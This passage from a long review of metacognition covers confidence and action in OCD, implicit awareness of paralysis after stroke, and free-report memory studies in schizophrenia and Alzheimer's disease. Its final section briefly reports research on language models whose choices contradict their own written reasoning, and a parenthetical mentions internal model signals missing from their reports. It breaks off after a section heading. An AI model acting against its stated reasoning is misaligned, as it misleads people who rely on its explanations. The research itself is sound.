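Another possibility is that highly compulsive members of the public are a different group from people with OCD. *Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive individuals* compares the two on another task. The highly compulsive people were as confident as the patients but less accurate, which made them overconfident, and their confidence was a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Results from online samples may therefore be poor evidence about patients.

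### Adolescent patients

Marzuki, Vaghi and colleagues (2022) made the most direct attempt to repeat the 2017 result in patients, in *Atypical action updating in a dynamic environment associated with adolescent obsessive–compulsive disorder*. They gave the bucket task to 27 patients and 46 healthy controls aged 12 to 19. The patients again had the higher learning rate, 0.90 against 0.61. The difference came from rounds with small errors, after which the patients' average was 1.45, so they typically moved the bucket past where the last particle had landed. When errors are small, though, a slightly larger move raises the ratio a lot, and moving three places after an error of two already gives 1.5. Patients who were not taking medication accounted for most of the effect.

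The coupling between confidence and action was 0.044 in the patients and 0.053 in the controls, a difference well within chance. Marzuki and colleagues suggest that healthy adolescents may not yet have learned to link the two, so the disorder would have little to impair. The healthy adolescents' coupling was close to that of the adult patients in 2017, which fits this explanation. But they proposed it after seeing the results, and testing it would require a study that follows people into adulthood.

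It is also unclear whether the adolescent patients' confidence was intact. It responded less to the size of their errors than the controls' confidence did, although the statistical model fitted the ratings poorly. Marzuki and colleagues also report that average confidence was the same in both groups, but they had already subtracted each person's mean rating from that person's ratings, which makes everyone's average zero.

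### Which measures can compare individuals

Some of the disagreement may come from the coupling measure. Researchers can compare people by their coupling only if it is a fairly stable trait. Loosen, Seow and Hauser (2024), in *Consistency within change*, had 330 British adults play the bucket task and got usable data from 219 of them when they played it again about three months later.

Coupling was consistent within a single session. When Loosen and colleagues split each person's rounds into two halves, the halves agreed well (0.76, where 1 is perfect). Between sessions, agreement fell to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means that people keep exactly the same scores, and researchers usually call anything below 0.5 low. Agreement was higher for the typical learning rate, at about 0.67 in quiet stretches, and for confidence, at 0.52. For the learning rate immediately after a jump, it was only 0.16,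 because nearly everyone moved the bucket the full distance and there were hardly any differences between people to reproduce.

An unstable measure correlates less strongly with other measures. If the true correlation between coupling and symptoms were 0.4, a reliability of 0.43 for the coupling measure would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.26 (0.4 × √0.43), even with a perfect symptom questionnaire. Detecting a correlation of that size dependably takes more than a hundred people. The 2017 study had 24 patients, so its correlation with severity could easily be due to chance. Small studies that find no correlation are also weak evidence that none exists.

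Loosen and colleagues had a large enough sample and found almost no correlation. Among the 219 people who played twice, obsessive-compulsive symptoms correlated −0.004 with coupling, −0.025 with average confidence and 0.011 with average learning rate. They tested questionnaire scores rather than the broader compulsivity dimension, so this contradicts Seow and Gillan's result for OCD symptoms more directly than their result for compulsivity. The data were collected in 2020, when frequent hand-washing was a reasonable response to the pandemic, but leaving out the questions that the pandemic might have affected made no difference.

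### A test with reminders

Boldt, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, studied reminders, which people use every day to compensate for forgetting. They had 600 adults from the general public play an online memory game and answer questions from six psychiatric questionnaires.

In the game, numbered yellow circles appear in a square and the player drags them to the bottom edge in order. Six special circles in each round flash blue, orange or magenta when they appear and then fade to yellow. When a special circle's turn comes, the player must drag it to the side of the matching colour, but may well have forgotten which side that is after moving other circles. In rounds with reminders, the player can drag a special circle close to the correct side as soon as it flashes, so that its position shows where it has to go. Players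 got 59% of the special circles right without reminders and 96% with them.

Before each round, players chose between earning ten points per correct special circle without reminders and a smaller amount, from two to nine points, with them. The computer sometimes overruled the choice, so that Boldt and colleagues could measure everyone's accuracy both ways. From these accuracies they calculated each player's optimal indifference point, the payment at which using reminders and doing without them would earn the same:

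optimal indifference point = 10 × accuracy without reminders ÷ accuracy with reminders

Take a player called Clara who gets 60% right without reminders and 100% with them. Unaided she earns six points per circle on average, so she should accept reminders whenever they pay more than six. Her actual indifference point is the payment at which her own choices switch, which Boldt and colleagues estimated by fitting a curve to them. Suppose it is eight. Her reminder bias is then 6 − 8 = −2, and when reminders pay seven she turns them down to earn six. The comparison allows for her memory, since a more forgetful player should accept reminders at a lower price. (The same kind of baseline can serve to judge language models.)

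Before they had heard of reminders, players also predicted what percentage of the special circles they would get right. Subtracting their actual unaided accuracy from this prediction gives their over- or underconfidence. The reminder bias is also calculated from unaided accuracy, so a lucky run could make the two measures appear related. To avoid this when testing the link, Boldt and colleagues calculated one measure from odd-numbered rounds and the other from even-numbered rounds.

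Clara might refuse reminders for different reasons. If she predicts 80%, holding out for eight points is sensible given what she believes, just as it was sensible for Tom to answer every quiz question. Boldt and colleagues call this the monitoring mechanism. If she correctly predicts 60% and still holds out for eight, the cause is something other than confidence, perhaps a wish to manage without help. They call this the direct mechanism. The control mechanism can be detected only by comparing people. Less confident players generally use more reminders, and if compulsivity impairs control, that relation should be weaker among highly compulsive players.

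Boldt and colleagues preregistered the predictions that compulsive people would show a weaker link between their confidence and their use of reminders, and that they would set more reminders, but the results supported neither.

More compulsive players set fewer reminders relative to their own optimum. Each additional standard deviation of compulsivity was associated with 0.14 standard deviations less reminder bias and 0.15 more overconfidence. Each unit of overconfidence was associated with 0.19 less reminder bias, so the route through confidence accounts for about 0.03 (0.15 × 0.19), a fifth of the total. The direct mechanism accounts for most of the rest, although the evidence for it is modest (*p* = 0.03). Boldt and colleagues suggest perfectionism as a cause but did not measure it separately.

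Boldt and colleagues found no sign of the control mechanism. Confidence predicted reminder use about as well in highly compulsive players as in others, with a difference of −0.01 per standard deviation of compulsivity. But the standard error was 0.04, so the data are compatible with a weakening of up to about 0.07, more than a third of the 0.19 link. Seow and Gillan found a weakening of 18%, which would be only 0.03 here. The study would probably have missed an effect that small, and Boldt and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small for this test.

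They also asked for confidence only once per player, so their result is about whether confident people set fewer reminders than unconfident people. Coupling in the bucket task is about whether the same person acts differently when they feel less sure. Someone could lose that ability even if confident people still set fewer reminders than unconfident people.

### What remains of the 2017 claim

The patients' high learning rate is the best-replicated finding. It reappeared in adolescents, although Vaghi worked on both studies. The evidence for weaker coupling between confidence and action in diagnosed patients still comes only from the original 24 patients. Marzuki and colleagues did not find it, and neither did another small patient study cited by Boldt and colleagues.

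A high learning rate does not by itself show that patients ignore what they know. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, a review that calls the replicability of these findings debated, lists other possible causes, including a belief that the environment changes more often than it does. A patient who thought the hidden position was always moving would have good reason to follow the latest particle, and would still lose confidence after a big jump. This patient's high learning rate would come from a mistaken belief about the game rather than a failure of control.

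These findings do not cast doubt on what patients say about their rituals. Boldt and colleagues note that patients report carrying out compulsions to reduce anxiety, to prevent something they fear, or automatically. Only the automatic compulsions are plainly a failure of control, since washing to relieve anxiety may in fact relieve it. The bucket task does not distinguish between these reasons, and it is not known whether patients recognise moving a bucket too far as excessive. Nobody asked the participants whether, like Teuber's card sorter, they expected their next move to be a mistake.

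## Paralysed patients who deny the paralysis but allow for it

A stroke can paralyse one side of the body, a condition called hemiplegia. Some patients deny the paralysis but act in ways that allow for it, whereas Teuber's card sorter knew that his next card was wrong and played it anyway. Patients who deny the paralysis claim that they can clap, tie a knot or climb stairs. When asked to raise the paralysed arm, they may insist that they have just raised it. Neurologists call this anosognosia for hemiplegia. Anosognosia is unawareness or denial of a deficit caused by brain damage.

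Some of these patients still allow for the paralysis, for instance by refusing tasks that need two hands. Researchers call this implicit awareness, though the term does not mean that the patient consciously senses anything wrong.

### How clinicians measure denial

Denial of paralysis is best known after damage to the right half of the brain, which paralyses the left side of the body. Estimates of its frequency range from 15% to 54%, depending on the method, according to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025). The denial often fades within weeks of the stroke. It can also vary within a conversation, and a patient may answer sensibly about the paralysis and then deny it moments later.

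The oldest systematic interview, from 1986, scores patients from 0 to 3. A patient who mentions the paralysis when asked what is wrong scores 0, and one who mentions it only when asked about the strength of the limbs scores 1. A patient who accepts it only after the examiner demonstrates it scores 2, and one who never accepts it scores 3. The interview is easy to do at a bedside, but Beccherle and colleagues warn that patients who hear the same questions repeatedly may learn the expected answers. A patient who knows about the paralysis may also fail to mention it at first because pain seems more important.

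A later questionnaire, the VATAm, asks patients to rate their difficulty with eight two-handed actions, each shown in a drawing, from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe problem). A caregiver rates the patient on the same actions, and the score is the caregiver's total minus the patient's. This measures the patient's calibration but treats the caregiver's ratings as correct. The range for mild anosognosia starts at 3.8. If the caregiver rates every action 3 and the patient rates every action 1, the score is 24 − 8 = 16, at the top of the moderate range.

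### Lifting a tray

Interviews and questionnaires record only what patients say. *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment* (Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues, 2010) therefore compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 30 patients with damage to the right side of the brain. The tasks were easier with two hands but possible with one. To lift a tray with two handles, for example, someone who knows that their left arm is paralysed puts the right hand under the middle of the tray, while someone who does not know takes the right handle, as if the left hand were about to take the other.

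Patients who denied their paralysis tended to approach these actions as if both hands worked, but patients' questionnaire answers did not always match their actions. Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, describe the result as a clear double dissociation, with mismatches in both directions. They also note that some of the disagreement could reflect differences between the tests, because words and actions were tested separately.

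Moro and colleagues therefore took both measures from the same task. They compared 12 hemiplegic patients who had anosognosia with 12 who did not. The examiner first asked how many hands the patient would use to lift each of five objects and hold it level: a wooden rod, a basin, an umbrella, a saucepan and a tray holding six glasses. All 12 patients with anosognosia said two. The examiner then demonstrated the action with two hands and asked the patient to do it.

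Moro and colleagues measured where each patient's working hand gripped the object, from 0% at the near end to 50% at the middle. Seven of the 12 patients gripped at or close to that end, consistent with their denial of paralysis. The other five averaged more than 25%, the preset threshold for implicit awareness. These five gripped closer to the middle even though they had just watched someone use both hands.

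The threshold makes the division look sharper than it was. The 12 averages, in ascending order, were roughly 0, 0, 9, 10, 16, 18, 20, 25, 27, 28, 29 and 40%. Five patients who admitted their paralysis averaged between 43% and 50%, so most of the implicitly aware patients got only about halfway to a sensible grip. They were also inconsistent, and one woman took the rod almost at its middle (44%) but the tray almost at its end (8%).

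Two of the 12 had largely admitted their paralysis when interviewed. PS, a 73-year-old man, scored only 1 out of 23 for unawareness. But in the lifting task he always said that he could use both hands, and he usually gripped as if he could. Moro and colleagues present him as a case of explicit awareness without implicit awareness, the reverse of the usual dissociation. However, what he said also changed in the task, so the dissociation may be between knowing about the paralysis in general and applying that knowledge to the object in front of him. The other patient, TD, acknowledged that his arm and leg were paralysed but thought that he could still manage everyday activities. He is one of the five whom Moro and colleagues counted as implicitly aware, so only four of those five denied the paralysis itself.

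Ignorance of what paralysis does cannot explain every case of denial. Moro and colleagues asked the patients whether they could do ten things, including driving and cutting meat, and then whether another hemiplegic patient, sitting opposite in a wheelchair, could do them. Two men misjudged their own ability on all ten but made no mistakes about the other patient. Luria had looked for the same difference in his patient with the frontal tumour, but the results were inconclusive.

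Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness*, found no implicit awareness of paralysis, though their study was very small. They watched eight patients attempt 16 two-handed actions, six of which a person could manage with one hand. Two hemiplegic patients who admitted their paralysis found one-handed methods for all six, such as holding a bottle between the legs to open it. Two who denied their paralysis never did, and one of them would turn the top of the bottle as if the other hand were holding the bottle.

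Two more of the eight had motor neglect, which means they barely used one arm although it wasn't paralysed. They too moved only one hand and made no adjustment for the other. Using one hand is therefore poor evidence by itself that a patient knows about a paralysis. In the tray task, the evidence is a change of grip that makes one hand enough.

### Choosing the easier errand

In *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala (2017) devised the Errand Choice Test, which consists of 16 pairs of everyday tasks, one usually done with one hand and the other with two. Without rating their arm or moving it, patients say which task in each pair would be easier in their current situation, for example combing their hair or folding a sheet in half.

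Some one-handed tasks are easier for everyone, so the scoring relies on healthy volunteers who answered twice, once as themselves and once imagining that they could not move one arm. The share who thought rubbing their nose was easier than clapping rose from 53% to 98% when they imagined the paralysis. A patient who chooses rubbing their nose gets 45 points, the difference between the two percentages. The maximum over all 16 pairs is 405, and a patient who scores below 318 counts as unaware.

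The test and the questionnaire gave conflicting results for 19 of the 71 patients (27%) with usable results in Cocchini and colleagues' study. The table lists these patients alongside those in the two lifting studies. For the Errand Choice Test, "acts" means choosing tasks, not performing them.

| | Denies, and acts as if both hands work | Denies, but allows for the impairment | Admits, but acts as if both hands work | Admits, and allows for the impairment |
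|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moro and colleagues, lifting objects | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Garbarini and colleagues, two-handed actions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cocchini and colleagues, Errand Choice Test | 18 | 15 | 4 | 34 |

The cut-offs may partly explain the 15 patients in the second column of the last row. Cocchini and colleagues set a strict cut-off for the new test to avoid calling aware patients unaware, whereas even mild overestimation on the questionnaire counts as anosognosia. A patient who slightly overrated a weak arm could easily fail the questionnaire and pass the new test. The choices are also a kind of report, since someone who says that folding a sheet would be harder than combing their hair has arguably already admitted some difficulty.

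The four patients with the opposite pattern are harder to explain this way. On the questionnaire, they rated their difficulties about as severely as their caregivers did, or more so, yet they judged too many two-handed tasks easier, a mistake that an interview would not reveal. Cocchini and colleagues suggest that such patients may be especially prone to risky situations, because they acknowledge the impairment but misjudge what it prevents.

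Data from a larger group of patients support the distinction between the two kinds of awareness. Beccherle and colleagues describe a 40-item battery that an international group gave to 131 stroke patients. A statistical analysis of which items varied together separated explicit from implicit motor awareness. But items that share a format also tend to vary together, so some of this separation may arise because examiners asked questions in one part of the battery and watched actions in the other.

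### Sentences that slow the patient down

Patients may also react to the subject of paralysis while denying that it concerns them. Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, tested seven patients who denied their paralysis and seven who admitted it. The patients had to complete short sentences without using the ending that first came to mind. Some sentences were about disability, some had other unpleasant themes and some were neutral. The patients also rated how much each sentence applied to them.

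Compared with patients who admitted their paralysis, those who denied it were slowed more by sentences about the deficit than by other unpleasant sentences. Yet they rated the sentences about the deficit as irrelevant to themselves. Six of the seven deniers showed this pattern individually.

Fotopoulou and colleagues' comparison with other unpleasant themes makes general distress an unlikely explanation for the delay. But the deniers may have found this subject difficult for a particular reason. Doctors and relatives had presumably been contradicting them about it since the stroke, and a person can be sensitive about an accusation without believing it. Even if the delay reflects knowledge of the paralysis, it isn't a way of compensating for it, and it doesn't show that the knowledge would stop a patient from trying to stand up.

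### Evidence that the paralysed hand is part of the plan

Other experiments suggest that some deniers plan movements with the paralysed hand. When people draw a straight line with one hand while drawing a circle with the other, the line tends to bulge. In *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012) asked patients with anosognosia to draw lines with the healthy hand and circles with the paralysed one. The paralysed hand stayed still, but the lines became oval, as though that hand were drawing circles.

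V. S. Ramachandran reported in 1995 that patients with anosognosia consistently chose two-handed tasks over one-handed ones, and he concluded that they had no tacit knowledge of their paralysis. His study inspired the Errand Choice Test. The review *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* cites a study in which about a third of patients falsely claimed to have moved when they tried to use one arm, and about half when they tried to use both.

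A common explanation of such claims is that the brain's system for checking its own movements is damaged. When a person plans to raise an arm, the brain predicts how the movement will feel, and a mechanism called the comparator checks this prediction against sensory feedback. If the arm fails to move, the comparator detects the mismatch. A patient whose comparator is damaged can still intend to draw a circle with the paralysed hand, and the intention bends the line drawn by the other hand, but the patient does not notice that the circle was never drawn.

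Moro and colleagues suggest that the comparator still works in patients who shift their grip, although its output does not reach what they say. In Nelson and Narens's terms, these patients would have monitoring that guides control but not verbal report. (Researchers also find internal signals in language models that are absent from the models' reports.)

The two sets of results need not conflict, since different patients may have different damage. The same patient might also plan to draw circles with a paralysed hand in one task and lift a tray by the middle in another. Giving both tests to the same people would show whether the oval lines and the shifted grip occur in the same patient.

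### Knowledge, habit or a tipping tray

A patient who takes a tray by the middle may simply have formed the habit over weeks of carrying meals with one hand. The timing of the strokes in Moro and colleagues' study fits this explanation. The five patients who shifted their grip had their strokes an average of 97 days before testing, compared with 58 days for the other seven. The two who never shifted it at all were tested after only 22 and 33 days. With so few patients, these differences could be due to chance, and one of the five had been paralysed for only 43 days.

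Patients could also learn during the test. A tray held by one handle tips, and anyone who feels it tipping may move their hand towards the middle next time without knowing why the other side dropped. Moro and colleagues presented each object four times and reported the average position, which cannot distinguish a patient who found the middle at once from one who found it on the third attempt. The grip on the first attempt, before the object leaves the table, would be much better evidence. Using an unfamiliar object would also help rule out habit.

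Even if the patient learned the new grip, the brain must have registered that the old one fails. But it may have registered only that trays tip, not that the arm is paralysed. The adjustment should extend to new tasks, such as opening an umbrella or getting out of bed, if the patient implicitly knows about the paralysis, but not if the patient has learned only about trays.

Many of these patients also have spatial neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space, usually the left. A patient might grip the right end of a tray because they overlook the left end, and so seem unaware of the paralysis. To check this, Moro and colleagues tested five patients who had neglect but admitted their paralysis, and all of them gripped near the middle. Neglect alone therefore does not produce the grip at the end. It could still distort the results, because a patient who aims for the middle but overlooks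 part of the left side will grip too far to the right. Some of the grips between the middle and the right end may have been attempts to hold the tray at the middle with one hand.

Finally, the patients may know about the paralysis but be unable to bear saying so, just as the old man may be too proud to admit that he forgets. Moro and colleagues discuss the proposal that denial is a defence against a painful fact. The slowed responses in Fotopoulou and colleagues' study would also fit this explanation. However, four of Moro and colleagues' 12 patients acknowledged all their other deficits, such as problems with memory or attention, so a general reluctance to admit illness cannot explain their denial. Their denial could still be a defence against the paralysis alone, which the lifting task cannot rule out.

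### What each kind of awareness makes possible

Therapists need to know which compensations a patient can use. Crosson and colleagues matched each of their four kinds of compensation to the awareness it requires. For someone with a paralysed left arm, the scheme works as follows.

| Awareness | What the patient can do | Compensation it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foresees, before reaching for a tray, that two hands will not be available | Anticipatory: takes the tray by the middle from the start |
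| Emergent | Notices the problem when the tray tips | Recognition: puts the tray down and changes grip |
| Intellectual | Knows that the arm is paralysed, but may not think of it at the right moment | Situational: follows a fixed rule of never carrying trays |
| None | Does not know that anything is wrong | External: someone else carries the tray |

This scheme does not include implicit awareness. A patient who denies the paralysis and expects no difficulty, but still takes the tray by the middle, is compensating without any of the awareness the scheme requires. Moro (2013), in *The interaction between implicit and explicit awareness in anosognosia*, argues that emergent awareness leads patients to use corrective strategies that patients with only implicit awareness do not use. This is hard to reconcile with the 2011 results unless a shifted grip is too small an adjustment to count as a strategy.

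The 2011 study also measured emergent awareness. The experimenters asked patients to do five two-handed actions, such as tying a knot and dealing cards, and recorded when the patients realised they could not do each one. Patients scored 3 if they realised on hearing the request, 2 if they realised during the attempt, 1 if they realised after failing, and 0 if they never realised. Three of the 12 patients stood out, with totals of 8, 9 and 14 out of 15.

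None of those three was among the five who had shifted their grip. Across all 12 patients, those who scored higher on one task tended to score lower on the other (*r* = −0.68). The woman who scored 14 had gripped every object at the very end, as if her left hand would take the other side. Yet in the second task, she realised just from being asked that she would have trouble with four of the five actions. Perhaps patients who work around the paralysis fail less often and so have fewer chances to notice it. The two kinds of unawareness were also associated with different brain damage, although Moro and colleagues caution that these comparisons rest on very few patients.

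These results are hard to reconcile with Crosson and colleagues' pyramid, in which emergent awareness requires intellectual awareness. The three patients with the most emergent awareness all had the worst possible score on the interview's general questions about their illness. TD had a perfect score on those questions but only 3 out of 15 for emergent awareness. In 2001, Beatriz Abreu and colleagues tested the hierarchy in a wider group of people with brain injuries by comparing patients' judgements of themselves with those of rehabilitation specialists. They found no support for the hierarchy.

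If the levels do not build on one another, a therapist need not persuade a patient to admit the paralysis before starting other work. Moro and colleagues suggest that attempting actions may help some patients become aware of their paralysis, while others may recover faster if therapy relies on what they already do implicitly.

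## Withholding doubtful answers in schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease

The quiz that Ruth and Tom played is a simplified version of free report, a memory test in which people may decline to answer. A witness in court can do this by saying "I don't remember". *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) scores such a witness in two ways. If five people were present and she correctly names three, her quantity is 60% and her accuracy is 100%, because everything she said is true. If she also names someone who wasn't there, her accuracy falls to 75% but her quantity stays the same. When people must answer every question, the two scores are always equal, so a forced test cannot show how well someone chooses which answers to give.

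### The procedure

Free report has two phases. In the first, participants answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate their confidence in each answer. In the second, they see the same questions again and choose which ones to answer, usually winning money for right answers and losing it for wrong ones. (Researchers put similar choices to language models, asking them to keep or withdraw an answer or letting them abstain when errors carry a penalty.)

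In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, as in the earlier quiz, people give an answer when their confidence in it reaches a threshold. Suppose Helen and Paul answer the same ten questions, gaining five francs for each right answer and losing five for each wrong one. In the first phase they give the same answers with the same confidence, but in the second they make different choices.

| Confidence | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
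|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Helen | gives | gives | gives | gives | gives | gives | withholds | withholds | withholds | withholds |
| Paul | gives | withholds | withholds | gives | gives | gives | gives | withholds | withholds | gives |

Researchers measure both monitoring and coupling with gamma, the statistic that Nelson and Narens preferred. For monitoring, they pair each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 24 pairs here. Confidence is higher for the right answer in 23 pairs and lower in one, so gamma is (23 − 1) ÷ 24 = 0.92. For coupling, they pair each answer given with each answer withheld and calculate gamma the same way.

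| | Measure | Helen | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Share right when answering everything | 60% | 60% |
| Monitoring | Gamma between confidence and correctness | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Coupling ("control sensitivity") | Gamma between confidence and giving the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold ("response criterion") | Confidence level that best divides answers given from answers withheld | between 40% and 60% | none fits well |
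| Accuracy | Share right among answers given | 83% | 67% |
| Winnings | | 20 francs | 10 francs |

Paul and Helen both give six answers, so he is no more reckless than she is. He loses money because he chooses his six without regard to his confidence. Caution is separate from coupling. If Helen had insisted on 85% confidence, she would have given three answers, all correct, and won 15 francs, and her coupling would still be 1. Ruth, who answered everything, would have no coupling score because gamma requires at least one withheld answer.

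Withholding doubtful answers usually raises accuracy, the share of given answers that are right, but lowers quantity, the share of all questions answered correctly. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person whose confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If this person answers every question, half the answers are right. Setting a confidence threshold of 50% for answering raises accuracy to 75% and lowers quantity only from 50% to 41%. A threshold of 80% raises accuracy to 90% but lowers quantity to 25%. Their earlier experiments with people show a similar pattern. Being free to withhold answers raised accuracy by 19 points and lowered quantity by three. When a single error would forfeit all their winnings, people gained a further 15 points of accuracy but lost 13 of quantity.

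In another of their simulations, confidence was unrelated to correctness, so withholding answers lost correct ones without raising the accuracy of the rest. Healthy people follow their confidence even when it is a poor guide. Koriat and Helstrup report that the correlation between a person's confidence and their decisions to answer averages 0.95 or more. So poor monitoring alone should not produce behavior like Paul's.

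### Schizophrenia

Danion, Gokalsing and colleagues (2001), in *Defective Relationship Between Subjective Experience and Behavior in Schizophrenia*, gave the test to 18 healthy people and 18 outpatients with schizophrenia, an illness that can involve delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. The test had 120 general knowledge questions, such as what colour emeralds are. In the second phase, the first 60 questions carried no reward, and participants could win or lose five francs on each of the other 60.

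The patients' coupling was weaker than the controls' (*F* = 5.52, *p* < 0.03). Given the group sizes, the difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.5. A difference of 0.8 would place the average patient below nearly four in five healthy people. But healthy people's coupling is usually close to its maximum and varies little, so a handful of inconsistent decisions per patient could produce a difference this large. The patients were certainly not all like Paul, because being allowed to withhold answers improved their accuracy about as much as it improved the controls'.

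The patients' monitoring was also worse, by a similar amount. They were as confident as the controls in their right answers but more confident in their wrong ones. Danion and colleagues concluded that both monitoring and control were impaired, so this is not a clear example of impaired control with intact monitoring.

The patients also had a higher threshold, which rules out that they simply blurted out whatever came to mind. Money raised the threshold by a similar amount in both groups, so the patients evidently cared about it and could adjust their caution to the stakes. This makes low motivation a less likely explanation, although a study with 18 people per group could easily miss a modest difference in how the groups respond to money. The threshold figures should be read with some caution, because a single threshold describes a person's choices less well when their coupling is weak. For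 example, the best threshold for Paul would correctly predict only seven of his ten choices.

Lower intelligence does not seem to explain the results either. The patients had lower IQs on average, but comparing 12 patients with 12 controls of similar IQ led to the same conclusions. General memory loss could have lowered the monitoring score, since poor monitoring in schizophrenia appears mainly in studies that do not match patients and controls on task performance. It is a weaker explanation for the coupling score, which compares confidence with decisions regardless of whether the answers are right.

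Unreliable ratings are a more serious problem. Participants rated their confidence in the first phase and decided what to answer in the second. A patient who felt 80% sure at first and 40% sure later could follow their confidence perfectly in the second phase and still appear to ignore it. Careless marks on the rating scale would have the same effect. Either kind of noise would lower both the monitoring and coupling scores, which is what happened. Danion and colleagues mention unstable subjective experience as a possible cause. Asking for each rating twice would show how much of the difference unreliable ratings explain.

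Koren, Seidman and colleagues (2004), in *The neuropsychological basis of insight in first-episode schizophrenia*, largely avoided the delay between rating and decision. They gave 64 cards of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to 30 patients in hospital for their first episode of schizophrenia or a closely related disorder. After placing each card, but before hearing whether it was right, patients rated their confidence and decided whether the card should count. A card that counted earned ten cents if right and lost ten if wrong, so Teuber's card sorter could have avoided losing money by not counting the cards he expected to get wrong.

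The researchers also checked that patients understood the rating scale. Each patient first read five short stories, including one about a woman who was absolutely sure of her mother's name, and marked how confident the person in each story was. Patients started the card test only after marking all five sensibly. Examiners rated effort and signs of psychosis during the session, and every patient fell in the normal to mildly abnormal range.

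Patients with weaker coupling were less aware of their illness overall (*r* = −0.52, where higher scores mean less awareness). The correlation was stronger for awareness of what their medication did (−0.67). How well confidence separated right cards from wrong ones barely correlated with overall awareness (−0.06) but did correlate with awareness of current symptoms (−0.41). The usual card-sorting scores did not significantly correlate with any awareness measure.

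Koren and colleagues reported 55 correlations between card-sorting measures and awareness, so some would look strong by chance. The correlation for medication remains significant after a strict correction for that many tests, but the one for overall awareness does not. They also describe several patients with poor insight whose decisions about which cards to count seemed at times independent of their confidence. These patients come closest to Paul. But the study had no healthy controls, so it cannot show that coupling was lower than normal in the group as a whole, and it does not replicate the 2001 result. *Real-world cognitive – and metacognitive – dysfunction in schizophrenia* (2006) proposed the method for wider clinical use but still described the researchers' data as preliminary.

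The clearest report of spared monitoring with impaired control comes from a different task. In *Preserved memory monitoring but impaired memory control during episodic encoding*, Bacon, Izaute and Danion (2007) had patients and controls study items that appeared different numbers of times, predict whether they would remember each item, and choose how long to study it. The patients' predictions were lower than the controls', but they still varied with repetition and were just as good a guide to what the patients later remembered. However, the patients' study time did not vary with repetition in the normal way.

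This suggests that the monitoring problem in the 2001 study does not extend to every kind of judgement. It is less clear whether the unusual study times reflect a failure to act on the predictions. None of the patients reported using an effective technique for memorising, and someone who only stares at a word may see no point in staring longer at one word than another. In that case, the patient lacks a good way to study, and using their predictions better wouldn't help much.

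### Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease produces a pattern close to the opposite. In *The effects of repetition on allocation of study time*, Moulin, Perfect and Jones (2000) showed patients and healthy people of the same age lists in which words appeared once, twice or three times. They measured how long participants studied each word before saying they were ready to recall it, and asked how well they had learned it. Both groups needed less time for repeated words, but only the healthy group judged that they had learned those words better.

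Repetition still affected how long the Alzheimer's patients studied, but not their spoken judgements. In the schizophrenia study, repetition affected the judgements normally but the study times abnormally. Together, the results look like a double dissociation, although they come from different laboratories and nobody gave both groups of patients the same test.

*Evidence for intact memory monitoring in Alzheimer's disease* (2000), by the same three researchers, found that patients could tell which words were easy or hard to recall. They judged the easy words more likely to be recalled and spent longer on the hard ones, distinguishing between the two as well as healthy people did. Earlier studies had compared patients' predictions with their later recall, a method that makes monitoring look poor whenever recall is very poor. Testing whether judgements vary with the words avoids this problem,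 so general memory loss cannot explain the repetition result in this way. Misuse of the rating scale is also unlikely to explain it, because patients judged easy and hard words normally.

Memory loss may still explain the split between judgements and control, if patients forget that they have seen a word before. Patients with Alzheimer's disease often cannot say how many times they have seen a word, although earlier exposure still affects their performance on tasks that do not require remembering it. Moulin, Perfect and Fitch (2002), in *Metacognitive Processes at Encoding*, found the same split for repeated words, and evidence that judgements vary with repetition when people are aware of it. A patient who sees "candle" for the third time and believes it is the first has no reason to judge it better learned.

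The shorter study time is harder to interpret. Some signal of familiarity may reach the process that decides when to stop studying without reaching the patient's spoken judgement. If so, these patients would resemble the paralysed patients who take a tray by the middle while saying that both hands work. The commentary *Eliciting the implicit* similarly describes implicit and explicit routes to monitoring and controlling memory.

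But a repeated word may also just be quicker to read. If a patient spends a second less on "candle" because they recognise its letters faster, the object level has sped up and no control is involved. Measuring how quickly patients read repeated words aloud, with no instruction to learn them, would show how much of the time saved this explains. Another test would be to vary how much money depends on remembering a word. A patient who controls their study time should spend longer when the reward is larger, and reading speed alone would not produce that change.

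Even if the patients control their study time, they are responding to a property of the words by studying less, not compensating for their memory loss. The old man with the pill organiser does something extra because he forgets, and nothing in the repetition experiments corresponds to that.

These experiments also do not show whether people with Alzheimer's disease would withhold doubtful answers. General knowledge questions would be a good way to test this. Meunier Duperray and colleagues (2025) note that patients predict their memory for facts as accurately as healthy people do, but are worse at predicting their memory for recently learned material. If their confidence in factual answers is also as accurate as healthy people's, free report could test whether they act on it without their poor memory for new events confounding the result. The second phase would have to follow each question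 immediately, so that patients did not need to remember how sure they had been.

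## Language models that act against their own stated judgement

In the free-report experiments, people rated an answer first and decided later whether to give it, so they could change or forget the rating in between. A language model can write out its reasoning and make its choice in one reply, so it can still refer to the reasoning when it chooses. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) compared models' reasoning with their choices in a gambling game and found a mismatch that they and others call a knowing-doing gap.

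### A gambling game with buttons

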